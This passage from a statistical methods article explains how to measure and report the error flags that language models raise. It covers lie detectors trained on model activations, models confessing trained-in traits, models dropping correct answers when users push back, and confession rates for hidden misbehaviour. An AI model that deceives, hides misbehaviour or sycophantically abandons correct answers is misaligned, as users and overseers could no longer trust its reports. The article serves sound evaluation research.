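Reasoning made GPT-3.5 Turbo both better at telling the sentences apart and readier to flag them. If the model had answered directly, with its *d*′ still at 0.99, but lowered its threshold until it flagged 11.3% of the true sentences, it would have caught about 41% of the false ones. By this estimate, greater readiness accounts for roughly 20 of the 36 points gained and better discrimination for the other 17 (the parts don't sum to 36 because of rounding).

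That split assumes equal variance, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. If the spreads differed by as much as Cacioli found on trivia questions, direct answering would have caught between 38% and 48% of false statements at the same false-alarm rate, and reasoning would still lead by at least 10 points.

For Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning raised detection and lowered false alarms, so no index is needed to show that it helped. The published figures for this model are not fully consistent, but the false-alarm rate falls in both calculations. It falls from 9.4% to 8.3% when calculated from precision, and from 15.2% to 10.7% when calculated from the reported accuracy with equal classes.

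### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

The easiest result for a reader to use is a pair of detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. The experimenter chooses a tolerable rate, say 5%, and collects a calibration set of true statements that are not in the test. For each condition, the experimenter then sets the threshold so that the model flags 5% of the calibration set. Any difference in detection on the test statements reflects discrimination at that level of false alarms, without assuming normal curves. The report should also give the false-alarm rates on the test, since a threshold may not carry over exactly.

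The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how common false statements are in use, because precision falls as they become rarer. The table shows how much it falls for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column estimates the result if the reasoning condition had used a threshold strict enough to match the baseline's false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Its detection rate would then be about 36%, assuming equal variance.

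| Prevalence of false statements | Precision, direct | Precision, reasoning | Precision, reasoning at 3.8% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 85% | 84% | 90% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 21% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

If 5% of statements were false, the model would flag about 136 of every 1,000 in the reasoning condition as Kadotani and colleagues ran it, 29 of them correctly. With the stricter threshold it would flag about 55, 18 of them correctly. With direct answering it would flag 47, 11 of them correctly. The stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags correct, but the original catches more errors, so the choice between them depends on how much checking a reader is willing to do.

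Detection rates reported at a matched false-alarm rate are reliable only if the threshold was calibrated correctly. Cooney and colleagues repeated a 2025 experiment in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity. The published detector caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. The method was supposed to average the scores within each response and set the threshold so that 1% of responses exceeded it. The released code instead set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the responses. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection fell to 73.2%.

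The correction changed the detector's threshold, not its ability to separate lies from honest answers. Under the equal-variance assumption, a detector that catches 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 12% to catch 96%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could greatly alter the share of lies caught at the chosen threshold.

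The unit used to count false alarms matters for the same reason. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers a detector that checks every token of responses about 120 tokens long. To raise a false alarm in only 1% of error-free responses, the detector can flag only about 0.01% of their tokens. Two studies that both report "1% false alarms" could therefore differ in strictness by a factor of about 100 if one rate is per response and the other is per token.

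A very strict threshold can also make a useful detector look worthless. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, one type of detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely above chance, but an AUROC of 0.75. Under equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.95. At 1% false alarms, a detector with that *d*′ would catch only 8% or 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.54, so the low score comes largely from the threshold.

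### False confessions

False alarms also need measuring when the flag is a model's confession about its own traits. Cooney and colleagues asked three models about four traits, such as inventing citations and self-promotion, that other researchers had trained into different models for auditing experiments. The three models hadn't been trained to have these traits, so the researchers counted every confession as false. Each model answered 40 questions per trait, or 160 in total. Llama 3.3 70B confessed 31 times, with rates between 17.5% and 20% for each trait. Qwen3.5 27B confessed once and Qwen3.6 27B four times, with rates between 0% and 2.5% for each trait.

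Suppose a version of Llama with one of these traits confessed on 25% of the questions. With a false-confession rate of 20%, *d*′ would be 0.17, so a confession would carry almost no information. *d*′ would rise to 1.3 if the false-confession rate were 2.5%, as it was for Qwen. A study that trains a model to have a hidden trait and then counts confessions should also put the same questions to the model without the trait.

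### Challenges that make models retract correct answers

Some studies challenge the model after it answers instead of asking it for a verdict. Withdrawing a wrong answer counts as detecting an error, and withdrawing a right one counts as a false alarm. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows three of the models, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

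| Model | Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |
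| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned ten times as many right answers under the blunter challenge as when the user only expressed doubt, and it corrected one more wrong answer. GPT-5.2, by contrast, abandoned more right answers when the user only expressed doubt. A study that used one of these challenges as its treatment and counted only the corrected errors would miss nearly all of this.

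Saadat and Nemzer count only wrong answers that became right, so the last column is not a detection rate. It leaves out cases where a model recognised an error but replaced one wrong answer with another. Their summary score also obscures the trade-off between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones, because it gives one point for either.

The limit on reply length can change the result as much as the wording. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told small open-weight models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and capped the length of their replies. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. If we treat corrections as detections, *d*′ rises from 0.22 to 0.93. Both values are probably too low because they omit wrong answers that the model replaced with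 other wrong ones. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches the effect of step-by-step reasoning on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Lee also altered the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen3-4B, to try to stop it from giving in. The strongest setting reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. The intervention mostly made the model less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong.

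Whether a challenge improves accuracy overall depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Lee shows that it helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below

correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate).

For Qwen3-4B, this break-even point is 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. Its initial accuracy was about 66%, so the same challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies (within the margin of error) and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones. A model that was right 90% of the time would lose accuracy at either length if it had the same correction and abandonment rates as Qwen3-4B.

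An apology is not a reliable sign that a model has retracted its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model in Lee's study, opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. A coder who counted every concession as a flag would record far more false alarms than one who checked whether the answer had changed.

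## Reporting an improvement over a low baseline

In the invented example, the model flags 6 of its 200 false statements in the baseline and 24 in the treatment. All the following descriptions of that change are correct.

| Form (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Ratio of the detection rates | 12% ÷ 3% | 4 |
| Relative improvement | (12 − 3) ÷ 3 | 300% |
| Percentage-point difference | 12 − 3 | 9 points |
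| Reduction in missed errors | (194 − 176) ÷ 194 | 9% |
| Ratio of the odds of a flag | (24/176) ÷ (6/194) | 4.4 |
| False statements per extra catch | 200 ÷ 18 | 11 |

"Detection quadrupled" and "the model missed 9% fewer errors" both describe the same 18 statements. The percentage reduction in misses is close to the percentage-point increase in detection because the model missed nearly all of its errors at baseline.

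The false alarm rate rose from 1% to 8%, which can likewise be reported as a rise of 7 points or an eightfold increase. A paper reporting that detection quadrupled while false alarms rose by 7 points would make the result look better by using a ratio for detection and a difference for false alarms. Papers should report both rates in the same forms.

A ratio also hides where the rates started. Detection triples in both columns below.

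| Invented rates | 1% to 3% | 25% to 75% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Difference | 2 points | 50 points |
| Extra catches per 1,000 false statements | 20 | 500 |
| Reduction in missed errors | 2% | 67% |
| Ratio of the odds | 3.1 | 9 |

A model that goes from flagging 1% of its errors to flagging 3% still misses 97 of every 100, so users have little more reason to trust an unflagged statement than before. The odds ratio, which some statistical software reports by default, is close to the ratio of the two rates when both are low, but it is three times that ratio in the second column. Readers who mistake the odds ratio for the ratio of rates will overestimate the effect.

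### Ratios near zero

A ratio divides by the baseline rate, so the same gain in percentage points looks larger when the baseline is smaller. Adding 9 points to a baseline of 10% multiplies it by 1.9. The same 9 points multiply a 3% baseline by 4, a 1% baseline by 10 and a 0.1% baseline by 91. A rate that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, but the largest possible ratio grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero.

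If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined. Suppose the model catches none of 200 false statements in the baseline and 18 of 200 in the treatment. Analysts sometimes add a small constant to both counts, but adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 37 and adding 1 gives a ratio of 19. It is clearer to report "none of 200, then 18 of 200". A model with some ability to catch errors can still have a baseline of zero. With a true detection rate of 1%, about 13% of experiments with 200 independent false statements would record no catches.

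Luck in a small baseline count affects the ratio far more than the difference. In the invented example, two fewer catches in the baseline would have raised the ratio from 4 to 6, but the difference only from 9 points to 10.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare outcomes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks authors to report both the relative and the absolute effect on a yes-or-no outcome, each with a confidence interval. It warns that clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. In one of its examples of good reporting, 31.9% of one group and 38.2% of the other died or still depended on oxygen. The table reports a ratio of 0.84 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93) and a difference of −6.3 points (−9.9 to −2.7).

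Few trials follow this advice. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% did so. Sources also disagree somewhat about whether both measures are necessary. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* prefers absolute measures to ratios, while *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests that the rate in each group plus either measure can fully convey the result. For a study of flags, the two rates and their counts matter most, because a reader can calculate both measures from them.

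The usual argument for ratios is that they carry over better to new settings. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes that relative effects are generally more stable than absolute ones when the baseline risk differs, although they can lead readers to overstate an effect on a rare outcome. The results of Kadotani and colleagues by topic suggest that this stability may not extend to flags. Applying the ratio from persons and entertainment (9% to 32%) to the 40% baseline for geography and companies would predict an impossible detection rate of 142%. The percentage-point difference wasn't stable across topics either. To predict the effect on new statements, an experimenter needs results from statements with a similar baseline.

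A ratio is informative for questions about proportions. For example, the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a statement is false, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. In the invented example, detection rose fourfold and false alarms eightfold, so the odds that a flag is correct halved, from 6:8 to 24:64. They would halve at any prevalence of false statements if the two rates did not change with it. A ratio is also useful when both conditions have enough catches to estimate it well, but this is rarely the case with a baseline of 1% or 3%.

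### Intervals for a handful of catches

Suppose a different treatment raises detection from 1% to 3% on 200 false statements, that is, from 2 detected statements to 6. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates compatible with each count. Over many experiments, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a rate *r* measured on *n* statements is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). If the model flags 2 of 200 false statements, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, but a detection rate can't be negative. If the model flags none, the interval has zero width, even though the experiment hasn't proved that the model never flags an error.

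Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to its use on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for rates near zero. At a true detection rate of 1%, the textbook interval from 200 false statements would contain the true rate in only about 86.5% of experiments, mainly because it misses the true rate when there are no catches. The interval can therefore be unreliable even for a test with hundreds of statements if only two or three are caught.

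Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[ *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Catches among 200 false statements | Rate | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 2 | 1% | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 6 | 3% | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
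| 24 | 12% | 7.5% to 16.5% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

They also recommend a simple Bayesian interval, which gives almost the same limits for 2 catches in 200.

The Wilson intervals for 1% and 3% overlap, but this doesn't show whether the treatment helped. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls it a common error to report a separate interval for each group but none for the treatment effect, which the comparison is meant to estimate.

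### Testing the same statements twice

When both conditions use the same statements, their detection rates are correlated because both depend on which statements happen to be in the pool. If many of the errors are obvious, both rates will be high. A test for two independent samples doesn't account for this correlation. A paired test compares the conditions statement by statement, so differences in difficulty between statements largely cancel out.

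Miller shows that pairing two models' scores by question can reduce the variance of the difference between them without extra data. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the two models' scores on individual questions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which is an arithmetic error.)

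McNemar's test applies this idea to yes-or-no results. It ignores statements flagged in both conditions or in neither, because they don't favour either condition. Suppose that, under the treatment that moved detection from 1% to 3%, the model missed one of the two false statements it had flagged at baseline and flagged five it had missed. If the treatment had no effect, each of the six changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of at most one loss among six is (1 + 6)/2⁶, or 7/64. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.22.

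Other ways of getting from 2 catches to 6 would not have reached the conventional 0.05 level either. If the treatment had kept both baseline catches and gained four, p would be 0.125. If it had lost both and gained six, p would be 0.29. An exact McNemar test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than six changes, and with exactly six, they must all go in the same direction.

With a p-value of 0.22, the treatment may still have had an effect. An interval for the paired difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the treatment could have slightly reduced detection or caught another one in twenty errors. The number of detected errors tripled, but an approximate interval for the ratio runs from 0.75 to 12, so "detection tripled" would be a poor description of the treatment's effect.

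Valjakka and colleagues compared their labelling prompts with the exact McNemar test, since GPT-5-mini had labelled the same answers under each prompt. The factual criterion produced more correct labels than the support criterion for all three answering models (p < 0.0001 each time). Adding rules to the factual prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.70 to 0.79), but the researchers noted that this did not establish that the two versions were equivalent.

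### Statements that share an answer

McNemar's test assumes that the changes are independent. Two false claims in one answer may come from the same error, such as mixing up two people with the same name, and a model that flags one claim will probably flag the other. Suppose a treatment gains six catches and loses none, which gives p = 0.03. If the six catches are three pairs of claims from three answers, and both claims in a pair always get the same verdict, the experiment contains only three independent changes and the p-value is 0.25.

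Miller measured how much standard errors for Anthropic models' scores rise when they are clustered, which allows for correlation within groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made by translating 250 maths problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, where each passage has only three or four questions, it rose by about 10%.

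Many published intervals are probably too narrow for reasons like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing, who found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. We can calculate from that range that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

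A simple remedy is to resample whole answers instead of single statements when bootstrapping an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples paraphrases of the same question together. Valjakka and colleagues kept the three models' answers to each question together when they compared criteria and prompt layouts. Neither this method nor the clustered standard error works well with only a few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors fell short of their stated coverage on small tests, and a Bayesian model that included the grouping did better.

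Repeated runs of the same statement also form a group. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, a model's scores on two runs of the same questions can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but running 200 statements ten times doesn't provide 2,000 independent statements.

In an invented example, the model never flags 100 of the 200 false statements and flags each of the others with a probability of 0.2, so the expected detection rate is 10%. If we treat the 200 statements as a sample from a larger population, one run has a standard error of 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs per statement lowers it to 0.95 points. Treating the 2,000 results as separate statements would wrongly give 0.67 points. More runs can't lower the standard error below 0.71 points, because the remaining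 uncertainty comes from which statements were sampled.

Lowering the temperature to reduce the noise can also change the measured baseline. At temperature 0, a model that replies with a one-word verdict always gives the more probable one. In this invented case it would flag nothing, and the measured baseline would fall from 10% to zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise and recommends averaging repeated runs or, if the provider reveals the probabilities of the verdicts, using those directly.

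*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For a study of flags, the experimenter can run the baseline twice and analyse the second run as if it were the treatment. In the invented case, each run would catch about 20 errors, but the second would miss about 16 of those caught in the first and catch about 16 others. A treatment with similar gains and losses probably had no effect.

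### How many false statements a small gain needs

Before running an experiment, researchers can estimate how many statements they need to detect an effect of a given size. Let *g* be the share of false statements that the treatment newly catches, *l* the share it loses, and *δ* the difference *g* − *l*. For one run per condition on the same statements, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*g* + *l* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

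The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 if the effect is real. The table assumes the treatment loses half of the baseline's catches, as in the example with one loss and five gains. The number of losses is hard to guess in advance, so a pilot run is useful.

| Detection rate (invented) | Difference | Ratio | False statements needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% to 3% | 2 points | 3 | about 580 |
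| 3% to 4% | 1 point | 1.3 | about 3,100 |
| 3% to 5% | 2 points | 1.7 | about 970 |
| 3% to 12% | 9 points | 4 | about 110 |
| 25% to 27% | 2 points | 1.1 | about 5,300 |
| 25% to 75% | 50 points | 3 | about 16 |

The exact McNemar test needs somewhat more false statements, especially in the last row, where the approximation is rough. A gain of 2 percentage points is easier to establish from a baseline of 1% than from one of 25%, because fewer statements change by chance. But establishing a tripling of the rate takes 580 false statements from a baseline of 1% and at most a few dozen from 25%.

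These counts include only false statements, so an experimenter would have to collect about 2,900 statements to get 580 false ones at a prevalence of 20%. At the 1.7% prevalence that *HalluPeer* found in conference reviews, the experimenter would need about 34,000 reviews. The number of true statements needed to measure false alarms requires a separate calculation. Both numbers rise if the statements come in groups.

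Repeated runs can substitute for some of the missing statements. In Miller's hypothetical test of 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten per question would lower the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 12.9 points to 6.8. (These figures are recalculated, because the published 13.2 and 7.5 carry over the slip in the variance.)

A study that is too small is also likely to exaggerate any effect it finds. With 200 false statements, the exact McNemar test requires a net gain of at least six catches, or 3 percentage points, to reach p < 0.05. If the true gain is 2 points, any statistically significant improvement will overstate the true gain by at least half.

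Adding statements until the result becomes significant creates a similar problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a review of 143 medical trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work. The trials with the fewest events reported the largest effects. An experimenter should therefore fix the number of statements in advance, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

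### Which number goes in the denominator

A percentage change is ambiguous unless the reader knows which value it is relative to. Janiak and colleagues report that one detector's AUROC fell by 45.9% when they replaced word-overlap labels with an LLM judge's labels. It went from 0.852 to 0.584, a difference of 0.268, which is 45.9% of the final score but 31.5% of the original score.

| Denominator | Calculation | Fall |
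|---|---|---:|
| The lower score, as published | 0.268 ÷ 0.584 | 45.9% |
| The original score | 0.268 ÷ 0.852 | 31% |
| The original margin above chance | 0.268 ÷ (0.852 − 0.5) | 76% |

A percentage fall is normally relative to the original value, so most readers would take 45.9% to mean that the score had dropped to about 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The published method overstates falls and understates rises. For example, Janiak and colleagues report another score's rise from 0.521 to 0.605 as 13.9%, although it is 16% of the original value.

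The same paper also uses the conventional method, dividing each rise by the original score, in a test where the researchers lengthened answers by repeating sentences. For the eRank detector on Llama's answers, the paper gives the fall in average score from 0.765 to 0.638 as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

Dividing by the original score understates how much ability a detector has lost. A detector that fell from 0.852 to 0.5, the chance level, would have lost all its ability to separate true answers from false ones, but the conventional calculation would show a fall of only 41%. The 76% in the table is the most useful percentage for judging how much of the detector's apparent ability came from the faulty labels. Reporting both scores and the chance level avoids having to choose one percentage.

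The choice of denominator can also make a detection rate unclear, as in OpenAI's result for confessions. In its December 2025 post, the company reports a 4.4% probability of "false negatives", averaged over evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI defines this as the probability that the model fails to comply and then does not confess, so the denominator includes answers in which the model did nothing wrong. In medicine, a false-negative rate is usually the share of ill patients whom a test misses. A reader who assumes that definition could wrongly conclude that the model confessed 95.6% of the time when it had misbehaved.

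If a share *m* of the answers in a single evaluation contain misbehavior, a figure of 4.4% would imply a detection rate of 1 − 0.044/*m*.

| Share of answers that misbehave | Misbehaved and did not confess | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 56% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 78% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 91% |

An average over several evaluations is even harder to convert into a detection rate. Suppose there are two evaluations with the same number of answers. In the first, the model misbehaves in 4% of answers and never confesses. In the second, it misbehaves in 60% of answers, including 4.8% of all answers where it doesn't confess. The average rate of unconfessed misbehavior is 4.4%, but the detection rates are 0% and 92%. Pooling the answers gives a detection rate of 86%, and averaging the two rates gives 46%.

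The joint probability is useful for showing how often someone would encounter an undisclosed failure under the test's conditions. It can't show by itself that a model has become better at confessing, because it also falls when the model misbehaves less. In the invented example, the equivalent measure is the share of all 1,000 statements that are false and unflagged, which is 19.4% in the baseline and 17.6% in the treatment. A headline of "only 17.6% false negatives" would be accurate under OpenAI's definition, even though the model fails to flag 88% of its false statements.

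### A minimum report

A report needs the four counts for each condition and the number of statements that changed between conditions, because published rates alone don't reveal those changes. The table supplies them for the invented example by assuming that the treatment missed two of the false statements the baseline caught and avoided two of the baseline's false alarms. It also assumes that each statement comes from a separate answer.

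| Minimum report (invented example) | False statements | True statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number tested | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged in both conditions | 4 | 6 |
| Flagged only in the baseline | 2 | 2 |
| Flagged only in the treatment | 20 | 58 |
| Flagged in neither | 174 | 734 |
| Baseline: flagged / unflagged | 6 / 194 | 8 / 792 |
| Treatment: flagged / unflagged | 24 / 176 | 64 / 736 |
| Baseline rate (95% interval) | 3% (1.4% to 6.4%) | 1% (0.5% to 2.0%) |
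| Treatment rate (95% interval) | 12% (8.2% to 17.2%) | 8% (6.3% to 10.1%) |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 9 (4.6 to 13.4) | 7 (5.2 to 8.8) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 4 (1.9 to 8.6) | 8 (4.1 to 15.6) |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |

The report should include the column for true statements even if the model raised no false alarms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* has a similar rule that authors who systematically check a medical treatment for harms should report the result even if they find none.

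If the two conditions used different statements, the paired rows don't apply, and the differences and ratios need intervals for independent samples. If several statements came from one answer, the report should give the number of answers and use intervals that account for the grouping. The report should also state how many replies were missing or unreadable in each condition, and which comparisons the researchers planned before seeing the results.

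The report should give the prevalence of false statements both in the test (20% here) and in the setting where people will use the flags. If only 5% of statements were false in use, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 43% to 14% with the baseline prompt and from 27% to 7% with the treatment.
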